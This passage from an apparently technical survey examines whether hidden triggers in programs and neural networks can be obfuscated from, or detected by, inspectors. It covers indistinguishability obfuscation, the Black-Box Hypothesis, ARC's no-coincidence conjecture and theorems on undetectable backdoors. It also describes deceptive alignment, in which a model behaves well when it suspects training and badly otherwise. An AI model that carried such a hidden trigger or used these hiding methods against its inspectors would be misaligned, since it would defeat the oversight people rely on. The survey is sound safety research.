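It also does not suggest that ordinary software is hard to obfuscate. Barhoush and colleagues show that their technique cannot extend to classical circuits, which Jain, Lin and Sahai have already shown how to obfuscate under falsifiable assumptions. For classical circuits that must stay hidden from quantum computers, they report neither a construction from standard assumptions nor a comparable barrier.

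### Programs with inputs of any length

The constructions described so far obfuscate circuits, but an agent may have to read a conversation or a set of files of any length. A Turing machine can handle such inputs, and a short one can run for a long time, while an equivalent circuit needs gates for every step. Paneth writes that researchers know how to obfuscate Turing machines so that the obfuscated program's size doesn't grow with running time. Its size does grow with the length of the longest input it must accept.

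In 2022, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin removed this dependence on input length for some pairs of programs. Their guarantee covers two programs only if there is a proof in Cook's theory PV that both give the same output on every input. PV is a weak formal theory that roughly corresponds to reasoning with polynomial-time computations, and it can prove simple algebraic facts such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. The security proof can then follow the steps of the equivalence proof instead of considering each input separately, which would be impossible with infinitely many inputs.

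The restriction leaves out some programs that are equivalent. Consider a program that takes positive integers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and outputs 1 if a^n + b^n = c^n and 0 otherwise. It always outputs 0, because Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But Wiles's proof uses much more powerful mathematics than PV. Unless PV can prove the theorem too, the guarantee doesn't cover this program and one that simply outputs 0, so obfuscated copies of the two may look different.

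Jain and Jin's method required subexponentially secure iO for circuits. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, showed that ordinary iO, in which an efficient attacker's advantage only has to be negligible, is enough when combined with other standard assumptions. The puncturing method of the previous section changes a program one input at a time. They found a way to change a randomized program on all inputs at once, so their proof doesn't need a separate step for each input. They can also replace iO with a falsifiable variant, which makes a claimed attack easier to check.

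Like iO for circuits, this guarantee doesn't directly cover adding a trigger. But it means that reading inputs of any length doesn't, in principle, prevent a program from being obfuscated.

### How long it would take to run

The constructions run in polynomial time, but the polynomials are enormous. *Obfuscation* puts the running time of the most rigorously justified schemes above λ^10, where λ is the security parameter and is usually 100 or 120. With λ = 100, λ^10 is 10^20 steps, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion steps per second. Each further factor of λ multiplies the time by 100, so λ^14 steps would take more than 300 billion years.

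Much of the overhead comes from putting one encryption scheme inside another. A user must run functional encryption again for each input bit, and that scheme contains homomorphic encryption, whose intermediate values can take up several megabytes. Jain and colleagues list a practical version of iO as an important open problem and would welcome one even if it needed new assumptions.

In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) removed the need to repeat the encryption for each input bit. Their obfuscator uses matrix products to move from one bit to the next. For pseudorandom functions with L input bits, the computation the old method needed, relative to a single decryption, grew at least as fast as L^5. In Diamond iO, this ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/L². They estimate that this part of the computation is at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster.

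The whole program speeds up by less than that factor because decryption now takes almost all of the running time. Suegami and colleagues estimate that the matrix products account for less than 10^−31 percent of it. *Obfuscation (Part II)* describes the remaining computation as "planetary" rather than "galactic", but still too large to run today. PSE, an Ethereum research group, listed obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits as a goal for 2026 and said this would be the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale".

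There is also less evidence that Diamond iO is secure. It relies on LWE, the form of evasive LWE in which the random choices stay secret, and a new assumption called all-product LWE. To obfuscate general circuits, it also needs an idealized model of a pseudorandom function. The counterexamples to evasive LWE don't automatically break Diamond iO, but they show that its general assumption needs restricting. A designer would have to choose between a scheme that has better security evidence but is too slow to ever run and a faster one that might not hide anything.

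Buterin thinks this could change if researchers make the conservative schemes faster one bottleneck at a time, as they did with SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone has carried out a computation correctly. It could also change if they get better at judging which new assumptions are safe. Even a program that took a day to run on a powerful graphics processor would have some uses, though few agents could work at that speed.

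### AI and the assumptions in 2026

AI has become a new source of attacks on cryptography. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. Working largely alone for about 60 hours, the model cut the number of operations needed to break the smallest test version from about 2^64 to 2^38. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. No iO construction described here uses HAWK, but the case suggests a few years of human review is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. This matters most for recent assumptions such as circular security with random opening.

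AI can also help researchers remove assumptions. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that Ragavan, and separately Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July 2026 to solve an open problem about encrypting messages in quantum states that nobody can copy. Both proofs show, without any unproved assumption, that an efficient scheme exists. A similar proof that iO can hide triggers would be much harder, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, no obfuscator can hide a trigger from an efficient inspector.

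The most serious threat to the established construction of iO concerns its pairings. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods.

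Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the weakness affects elliptic curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. According to the report, it applies only to a "weaker version", and its severity is unknown. Pairing groups also use elliptic curves, but only special ones, and Tangermann doesn't say whether the weakness affects those. As of early December 2026, no public attack breaks the decision linear assumption on an ordinary computer, but there is more reason to doubt the assumption than there was a few months earlier.

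If someone could efficiently recover x from g^x in these groups, an inspector could read the encoded secrets and recover the hidden program. This would work on programs obfuscated years before, as long as the inspector had kept a copy. Such an attack would also leave no unbroken construction of iO from well-studied assumptions.

None of the AI findings made public has undermined large-field LPN, sparse LPN or simple pseudorandom generators. The joint statement concerns weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and these three are mostly not in wide use. In 2022, Jain and colleagues reported that every known attack on their version of LPN took close to exponential time, about 2^(k^(1−δ)) steps, where k is the length of the secret and errors occur at a rate of 1/k^δ.

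The case for LWE's hardness is stronger after 2026 than some headlines suggested. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced in November solves certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), or a similar function, rather than 2^n. At n = 1,024, these functions give about 2^100 and 2^1,024 steps. Against current standards, however, the algorithm needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks.

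The algorithm doesn't apply to LWE without that structure. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attacks, quantum or classical, on mainstream unstructured systems, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. A designer who used structured lattices to speed up an obfuscator would take on more risk.

A designer can hide a check for a secret input or condition without general-purpose iO, because a compute-and-compare obfuscator can do it under LWE alone. For an inspector looking for triggers, this matters more than whether pairing groups stay secure, because even a complete break of them wouldn't affect this method.

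## Whether reading a circuit reveals more than running it

An inspector may learn little from reading even undisguised code. Barak and colleagues conjectured that no efficient reading method that works on every circuit can answer more questions about what a circuit computes than efficient testing can.

### A version of Rice's theorem for circuits

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem relies on programs that may run forever. Circuits always stop, so a version for circuits has to restrict inspectors to efficient algorithms. The obvious candidate is that no such algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of a circuit's function from the circuit's code.

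This is false, and Barak and colleagues give a simple counterexample, the property that C(0) = 0, meaning that the circuit outputs 0 on the all-zeros input. Some circuits have this property and others don't, and an inspector can check by running the circuit once, without reading its code. Barak and colleagues therefore changed the claim to compare reading a circuit with running it.

Let L be a set of circuits such that any two circuits computing the same function are either both in L or both outside it. Suppose an efficient randomized algorithm can decide from the code of any circuit C whether C is in L. The conjecture is that there is then an efficient randomized algorithm S, with only black-box access to C and knowledge of its size, for which

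C ∈ L ⇒ Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] > 2/3,
C ∉ L ⇒ Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 0] > 2/3.

Later researchers named this the Black-Box Hypothesis. It is a worst-case claim, covering only reading methods that are right about every circuit. Even if it is true, a method that fails on a few strange circuits could still work on the ones engineers usually write, and so help a reviewer with most designs.

### When the inspector knows something about the circuit in advance

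Inspectors often know what kind of program they have. Theorists model this with a promise problem, in which an algorithm has to be right only about circuits that meet a stated condition. Barak and colleagues proved that the promise-problem version of the conjecture is false if one-way functions exist.

The counterexample uses the unobfuscatable family. The promise is that the circuit computes the same function as some member of the family, and the question is whether a particular secret bit in that member's source is 1. Someone who reads the circuit can recover the source and look up the bit, while an efficient tester who can only run the circuit does barely better than guessing.

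This does not refute the original hypothesis, which also requires a right answer for circuits outside the family. Suppose a circuit matches a member of the family on every input except one. The recovery method may produce that member's source, and the inspector would then have to find the one input where the two differ, which is as hard as finding a trigger. Defining the property as whatever bit the recovery method returns may not work either, because two circuits with the same function but different gates might get different bits. The property would then depend on the gates as well as the function.

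Barak and colleagues hoped to replace the assumption that one-way functions exist with a weaker one. They point out that both versions of the conjecture fail if efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. If someone could also refute the promise version assuming that they cannot, that version would be false in either case.

### What P versus NP means for inspection

Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on any input. The answer depends only on the function the circuit computes, and if P = NP, an efficient algorithm can find it from the circuit's code. A tester who can only run the circuit cannot find it efficiently, because any untested input might be the only one that produces a 1. So if P = NP, the Black-Box Hypothesis is false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which helps explain why nobody has found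 one.

If P = NP, an inspector could also efficiently determine whether any input triggers unacceptable behavior. They would need a checking circuit that outputs 1 when the design's output is unacceptable. Feeding the design's output into it gives a combined circuit that outputs 1 exactly on the triggers. If any exist, the inspector can find one by repeatedly halving the set of inputs, as in the earlier search for an input on which two circuits differ. The inspector could also check whether a design ever differs from a trusted version by testing whether the XOR of their outputs can be 1.

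Even with such an algorithm, someone would have to write a checking circuit that recognizes unacceptable behavior, which may be hard for something like deception. The algorithm might also be too slow to use. If it took n^10 steps on a circuit with n gates, a circuit with a million gates would take 10^60 steps.

The hiding results in the earlier sections need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, such as the hardness of LWE or the existence of one-way functions, because a designer has to be able to generate hard cases on demand. P ≠ NP would mean only that no efficient method finds every trigger in every circuit. Designers might still be unable to produce circuits whose triggers are hard to find, and such circuits might be rare.

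### What a counterexample would have to look like

The Black-Box Hypothesis might also be false even if P ≠ NP. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017), Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is true, and that it fails only if circuit satisfiability is fairly easy. They proved the second claim for counterexamples of a certain kind.

Here, a property F is a function of a circuit's complete table of outputs, which has 2^n entries for n input bits. The sensitivity of F at a particular table is the number of entries that would change F's value if flipped alone. For the property "outputs 1 somewhere", the all-zeros table has sensitivity 2^n, because flipping any entry changes the value from no to yes. High sensitivity makes testing slow, because a tester who skips a sensitive entry may get the wrong answer.

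Impagliazzo and colleagues call F a strong counterexample if it meets two conditions:

- An efficient randomized algorithm decides F from a circuit's code.
- For almost every n, there is a function f* that has a circuit of size at most 2^(o(n)) and at which F has sensitivity at least 2^(Ω(n)).

Here o(n) means a function that grows more slowly than n, such as √n, and Ω(n) means one that grows at least as fast as a constant multiple of n. If a strong counterexample exists, then circuits of size 2^(o(n)) can solve satisfiability for all n-input circuits of size up to 2^(o(n)). The saving could be very large. At n = 100, 2^√n is 1,024, while 2^n is about 10^30.

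The proof turns the reading method for F into a search for triggers. To find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1, it does the following:

1. Use a standard randomized method, due to Valiant and Vazirani, to turn C into a short list of circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If C does, then with probability at least 1/2 some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
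2. Shift the inputs of each circuit on the list by a random string, so that this one input lands at a random place in the table.
3. XOR each circuit with the circuit for f*, and apply the reading method for F to the result.

If C never outputs 1, the XOR leaves f* unchanged, so F's answer stays the same. If C ever outputs 1, the XOR may flip exactly one entry of f*, and F's answer changes if that entry is sensitive. When half of all entries are sensitive, each attempt detects the trigger with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability that twenty attempts all miss it is at most (3/4)^20, or about 0.3 percent. When far fewer entries are sensitive, the proof uses another technique to raise the success rate.

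The result is stronger for symmetric and monotone properties. A symmetric property depends only on how many inputs give the output 1. Every nontrivial symmetric property has an easily computed f* at which at least half the entries are sensitive. If even one of these properties can be decided efficiently from code, polynomial-size circuits can solve satisfiability. A property is monotone if changing outputs from 0 to 1 can never turn a yes into a no. For monotone properties, it is enough that the sensitivity s grows faster than any polynomial in n and that f* has a circuit of size s^(o(1)).

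Another example is whether a much smaller circuit could compute the same function as a given one. Impagliazzo and colleagues take a circuit C and AND its output with that of a random function on a few new inputs. If C never outputs 1, neither does the combination, so a tiny circuit can compute it. If C has a trigger, an input that makes it output 1, then fixing that input turns the combination into the random function, so the combination almost certainly needs a large circuit. An efficient test for needlessly large circuits would therefore also detect triggers.

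These results suggest that a reading method with a large, general advantage over testing would also be a tool for finding triggers. But the tool might be hard to build, because it needs a circuit for f* at each input length, and the theorem guarantees only that such a circuit exists.

This theorem still does not prove the full conjecture. In 2017 it was unknown whether every property that is slow to test has high sensitivity on some table. Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture showed that it does, but the proof does not guarantee that this table has a small circuit, which the algorithm above needs.

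### Simpler code and weaker inspectors

Reading has a proven advantage over running for some restricted kinds of code. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests input bits one at a time and never tests the same bit twice on one path. An inspector can find out whether it ever outputs 1 by checking whether any path leads from the start to an output of 1. This is easy even for a flowchart with millions of boxes, but someone who can only run the program might need about 2^n runs, where n is the number of input bits. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that the Black-Box Hypothesis is therefore false for such programs, which can be proved without any unproved assumption. A reviewer who could insist on this format could find every trigger, although many functions have no reasonably small program of this kind.

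In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) varied both the code and the inspector. They called the original hypothesis still a major open problem, but proved versions of it for inspectors that can do only very simple computations. One class of such inspectors, AC0, consists of circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Small AC0 circuits can't compute parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

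Suppose an AC0 inspector could decide some nontrivial property from code. We may assume that the function that always outputs 0 lacks the property and that some circuit C has it. For any string y, write the code of a circuit

D_y(x) = C(x) AND parity(y),

with y built in as constants. If y has an odd number of 1s, D_y computes the same function as C and has the property. Otherwise D_y always outputs 0 and lacks it. The inspector's verdict on D_y would therefore reveal the parity of y. Since writing the code for D_y takes almost no computation, the inspector would have computed something that AC0 circuits cannot.

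Such an inspector can't even decide whether C(0) = 0. The same method works for inspectors with d − 1 layers that read circuits with d layers. If an inspector has to be right in every case and is too weak to follow a computation, it can learn nothing reliable from the code about the function being computed. Human reviewers and their software are far more powerful than AC0, so these results don't show what they can learn.

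Chapman and Williams also found a case in which the hypothesis is equivalent to a familiar open problem. In this case, the code is a nondeterministic circuit, which accepts an input if some additional string makes it output 1, and the inspectors are polynomial-size circuits. The hypothesis is then true exactly when polynomial-size circuits can't solve every problem in NP. They have no such equivalence for ordinary circuits.

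### Whether a surprising property always has an explanation

An inspector who can't work out a circuit's behavior alone might still be able to check someone else's explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect some explanation, though not necessarily a proof. In 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain the behavior of neural networks, turned this idea into a conjecture about circuits. Neyman published it in 2025 in the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

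The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate, and therefore the whole circuit, gives different outputs on different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which takes a circuit C and an explanation π, such that:

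- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random permutation. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2^40) end in 20 zeros, and each has a 2^−20 chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of none is roughly

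(1 − 2^−20)^(2^40) ≈ e^(−2^20) ≈ 10^−455,000.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

The center chose this property after simpler ones failed. It had considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check a few random inputs without needing an explanation. Always outputting 1 would also be unsurprising, because many natural kinds of random circuit compute constant functions.

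If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of 99 percent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that every circuit with no trigger has a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt. To see the connection, take any circuit C with n input bits and build a reversible one that maps

(x, y, z) to (x, y, z) if C(x) = 1, and to (x, y, z with every bit flipped) if C(x) = 0.

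If C(x) = 1 for some x, an input with z all zeros keeps its zeros. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when C never outputs 1.

An inspector might learn little from an accepted explanation. The conjecture promises an explanation even in the worst case, but it limits the verifier's mistakes only on random circuits. A designer's circuit need not resemble a random one, and the circuit just described is far from random. A verifier could accept an explanation for every circuit built this way, whether or not C has a trigger, and still satisfy the conjecture.

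### What the center wants from explanations

The Alignment Research Center hopes to use explanations to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test. Algorithms would process these explanations, which people might not understand. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see all three together. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

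The conjecture is only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a separate, partly informal hypothesis that an algorithm that follows a network's training could build an explanation in about the time the training takes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the algorithm would follow training because someone could in principle obfuscate the finished weights so well that analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

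An obfuscated circuit could still have a short explanation. If the original circuit has one, the designer could provide it along with the original code and the obfuscator's random choices. The inspector could then rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same circuit. But an inspector who receives only the finished design has no efficient way to recover this information, and a designer with something to hide has no reason to provide it.

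### Objections to the conjecture

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, as one of its proponents acknowledges in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The center's researchers replied that they expect an explanation only when a coincidence is too unlikely to occur by chance in any of the circuits considered.

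For n = 20, for example, Neyman's suggested random circuit would have 400 layers of 20 gates, each gate with three inputs and three outputs. There are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to choose the gates and wiring. If each resulting circuit had a 10^−455,000 chance of having property P, we would expect none to have it. Any that do should therefore have some special structure. This argument makes the conjecture plausible, but it relies on the assumption that unstructured circuits behave like random permutations, and it doesn't show that a short explanation can always capture the structure.

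The researchers also looked at random examples of small circuits with property P, and the circuits made it immediately obvious why they had it. They acknowledged that this might not hold for larger circuits.

The conjecture may be hard to prove or refute. Another commenter pointed out that no one could refute it by exhibiting particular circuits and proving that they have property P, because the proof would serve as a short explanation. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every verifier fails on some circuit. Neyman suspects that the conjecture is true but unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out a circuit that has property P purely by chance.

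In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, calls the general principle dubious but somewhat plausible. He is more worried about facts that a network has picked up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which nothing inside the network explains. If researchers may leave that fact unexplained, they might do the same with "the model behaves nicely when asked" and so miss a model that is only pretending. A researcher at the center replied in 2026 that the plan is now to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take only facts about the outside data as given. That would address the objection in principle, but the researcher said that separating the two still needed work.

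### Random neural networks

Engineers don't build neural networks from reversible gates, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for networks that could serve the same purpose as circuits built from those gates. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise it is unclear which behaviors would be surprising.

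Whether this happens depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5. In a very wide random network with ReLU, the correlation between the neurons' values for the two inputs rises to about 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and it approaches 1 as layers are added. If we subtract a constant from ReLU so that its average over normally distributed values is zero, the correlation instead falls to about 0.43 and then 0.36, and it approaches 0.

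Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, with a standard choice of weight sizes, the correlation shrinks toward zero if and only if a nonlinear activation function has this zero average. Their analysis ignores some small effects of finite width, and the network's width usually has to grow exponentially with its depth.

The proposed surprising property for a network is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. If there are 20 independent outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, an input makes them all negative with probability 2^−20, so about a million of a trillion inputs should do so. If none does, the network version of the conjecture implies that there is a checkable reason.

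They write that the no-coincidence conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure in a model. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models even when nobody put them there. Either way, the evidence would come from random circuits or networks. A trained network's weights are not chosen at random, and a designer can change them further to make a trigger hard to find.

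## Theorems on detecting hidden behavior in a model given in full

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain trained models can contain hidden triggers that no efficient inspector can detect, even given every weight and all the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this line of work to a class of deep networks.

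The 2022 theorems for inspectors who see the whole model cover two simple kinds of classifier. The first uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through fixed random waves and trains only the last step. Its proof assumes that certain lattice problems, closely related to LWE, are hard in the worst case. The second is a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and its proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a large group of mutually linked points hidden in a random graph. A weaker theorem, for inspectors who can only run the model, covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

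The 2026 theorem allows any number of layers, but the first must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The designer's hidden ability is to find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Even with unlimited computing time, an inspector can barely tell a clean model from an altered one. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 gives an advantage of about 1 percent.

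None of these theorems covers a large language model trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier extension to some language models, but it relies on iO, and even its clean models must contain obfuscated circuits. The clean models used for comparison in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) may also be ones that ordinary training would not produce. An inspector who knows what ordinary training produces might therefore find both the clean and the altered models suspicious.

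In all these results, the inspector must decide whether a model contains a trigger without being given any particular input. Christiano and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the inspector also receives an input and must decide whether it is a trigger. A monitor that did this for every input an agent receives could block the bad behavior as it happened, even if nobody had found the trigger beforehand.

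### The game

The game concerns a class F of functions with yes-or-no outputs and a small number ε. It has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The designer sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but the chance that it differs from f on a random input from D must be at most ε.
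4. A coin flip decides whether the inspector receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*. The inspector must say which.

The inspector has the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D. The designer knows the inspector's method in advance. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every designer with probability at least 1 − δ, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

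The trigger has to be random because otherwise nothing distinguishes the clean function from the altered one. If a designer could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one rare input and call either one clean.

The inspector also benefits because the designer must choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose F consists of password checks. A designer who saw x* first could let f be the check that accepts x*, and let f* accept some other random string. The inspector would then always receive a check for a random password and an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was f or f*. In the actual game, f almost certainly rejects x*, so f* has to accept it. The inspector can detect this by running the function once on the given input.

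### Learning what the clean function would have done

How well an inspector can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on them. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, functions that output 1 above some cutoff and 0 otherwise can produce either output on 5, but none outputs 1 on 5 and 0 on 8. The same limit applies to any two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1. Functions that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it can produce all four patterns on 5 and 8. They cannot output 1 on 5 and 11 but 0 on 8, and the same problem arises for any three numbers, so their VC dimension is 2.

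Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence an inspector with unlimited computing time can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity within a constant factor of dε. The inspector can therefore win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, and otherwise cannot.

The inspector's method is to predict what the clean function would have output on the given input, and to compare this with what the given function does. Suppose d = 100 and ε = 10^−5:

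1. Draw about m = 1/(5ε) = 20,000 random inputs from D and run the given function on them.
2. Use only these examples to predict the output on the given input. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most d/m = 0.5 percent.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times with fresh examples. If most of the predictions differ from the given function's actual output, report a trigger.

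This works because the examples rarely include any of the altered behavior. The chance that at least one of 20,000 inputs falls where f and f* differ is at most 20,000 × 10^−5, or 20 percent. So on average, at least four out of five predictions come from examples that match the clean function exactly. Most of those predictions will match the clean function's output at x*, which is the opposite of f*'s output.

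If the function is clean, a false alarm requires more than half the predictions to be wrong, which happens with probability at most 2d/m = 1 percent. If the function is altered, the probability of missing the alteration is at most 4d/m = 2 percent. This bound is higher because contaminated examples may already have made some votes wrong. The two bounds average 3d/m = 1.5 percent. Unusually many sets of examples could also contain altered behavior, but with r votes the probability of this is at most e^(−r/200). For 2,000 votes, that is about 0.005 percent, and the inspector runs the function about 40 million times.

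The bound of 1.5 percent is 15dε, so the method gets better as the trigger gets rarer. The inspector already has the trigger and only needs uncontaminated examples to compare it with, unlike in ordinary testing, where rare triggers are the hardest to find.

The designer can make any method fail at a rate at least proportional to dε. Suppose the designer takes 100 inputs that the class shatters, gives 99 of them probability ε each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. The designer picks the clean function's outputs on all 100 at random. If the trigger is one of the 99, the designer flips only the output on that input. The altered outputs look just as random as the clean ones, so the inspector can only guess. With ε = 10^−5, a random input is one of the 99 about 0.1 percent of the time, so every method fails at least about 0.05 percent of the time.

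Christiano and colleagues also considered an inspector that samples a function from F at random instead of learning from examples. Functions close to the given one are much more likely to be sampled, and the inspector checks whether the sampled function agrees with the given one on the input. This does almost as well, with an extra logarithmic factor in the failure rate.

### What the theorem means for large models

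The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a billion parameters, a failure bound of 1.5 percent requires ε to be about 10^−12, and each vote then needs 200 billion examples. The prediction algorithm also takes exponential time. The theorem shows that the inspector has enough information to recognize a trigger, but it doesn't give a practical way to do so.

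Requiring ε to be so small may be reasonable for a trained model. If training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters and the altered behavior appeared much more often than 1/d, ordinary training would encounter it often enough to remove it.

The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious limitation. Christiano and colleagues wanted to model deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it has clues that it is in training and badly when those clues are missing. Such a trigger depends on how the system reasons about its situation and is not drawn at random from the training inputs. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a new model trained from scratch might develop the same deceptive behavior as the old one, in which case the vote would not reveal it.

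A human designer can also create a case the theorem does not cover by choosing a trigger that does not come from D. For example, if D is ordinary customer email, the trigger could be a passphrase that no customer would ever write. The inspector's examples then provide little evidence of what a clean model would do with that passphrase.

### Inspectors with limited time

A class of functions is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a program that is right on almost all inputs from the same distribution. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is smaller than one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. The inspector uses the same vote but replaces the slow prediction algorithm with the efficient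 learning algorithm.

The vote only runs the given function, so obfuscating the code would not defeat it. The argument requires only that the clean function belong to the learnable class, so the vote would still work if a designer added any kind of trigger to an easily learned function, provided that the trigger is random and rare enough.

Detection can be easy even when learning is hard. For example, no one can efficiently learn a function drawn from a set of 2^n random functions on n-bit inputs, but any two functions in the set almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs. The designer therefore has no altered function close enough to the clean one, and the inspector wins by default. Christiano and colleagues also give a less trivial version, in which each function may have one exception written openly in its description. The inspector only has to check whether the given input is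 the exception. These examples need either a shared source of random answers that every program can consult or enormous lookup tables. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would remove that need.

If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, general programs, modeled as polynomial-size circuits, are not efficiently defendable. Even if the designer may change the output on only one of the 2^n inputs, no efficient inspector can beat guessing by more than a negligible amount.

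In the proof, the clean function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a one-bit output, and f* gives the opposite output at x* alone. The proof compares them through an intermediate program g, which uses a key punctured at x* and has the correct output for x* stored separately. The chain is

(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (g, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

The first two pairs have exactly the same distribution, because x and x* are both random inputs and f does not depend on either. In the next step, f and g compute the same function, so iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable. The programs g and f* differ only in the stored bit, which is correct in g and flipped in f*. The correct bit looks random to someone who has only the punctured key, so they can't tell whether the stored bit is correct or flipped.

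This result is stronger than the earlier one by Boyle and colleagues, in which iO keeps the inspector from finding the trigger. Here the inspector cannot recognize the trigger even when given it. Voting does not help because nobody can efficiently predict a pseudorandom function from examples.

The clean function in this proof is itself obfuscated and its outputs look random, so it is unlike most programs that anyone would want to approve. The result also depends on the inspector seeing only the finished program. Christiano and colleagues point out that an inspector with the original, unpunctured key could easily detect the trigger by computing the correct output and comparing it with the program's.

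Outside help can also change whether an inspector can detect hidden behavior. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* describes a variant in which an AI that may be malicious supplies a program that is supposed to copy a trusted function. Before deployment, the inspector can query the trusted function and talk to the AI. The inspector records the trusted function's outputs on n³ random inputs and considers every function in the class that matches all of them. Almost all of these candidates will agree with the trusted function on a random trigger, so the inspector can flag any input on which the supplied program disagrees with more than a small fraction of the candidates.

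Counting the candidates would take the inspector far too long, but the AI can count them and prove the answer through an exchange of messages designed to expose false claims. This lets an efficient inspector win more than 98 percent of the time, even when the class is polynomial-size circuits. However, the AI may have to do extremely hard computations and must supply a proof for each input after deployment, and the trigger must still be random.

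### Checking the path through a decision tree

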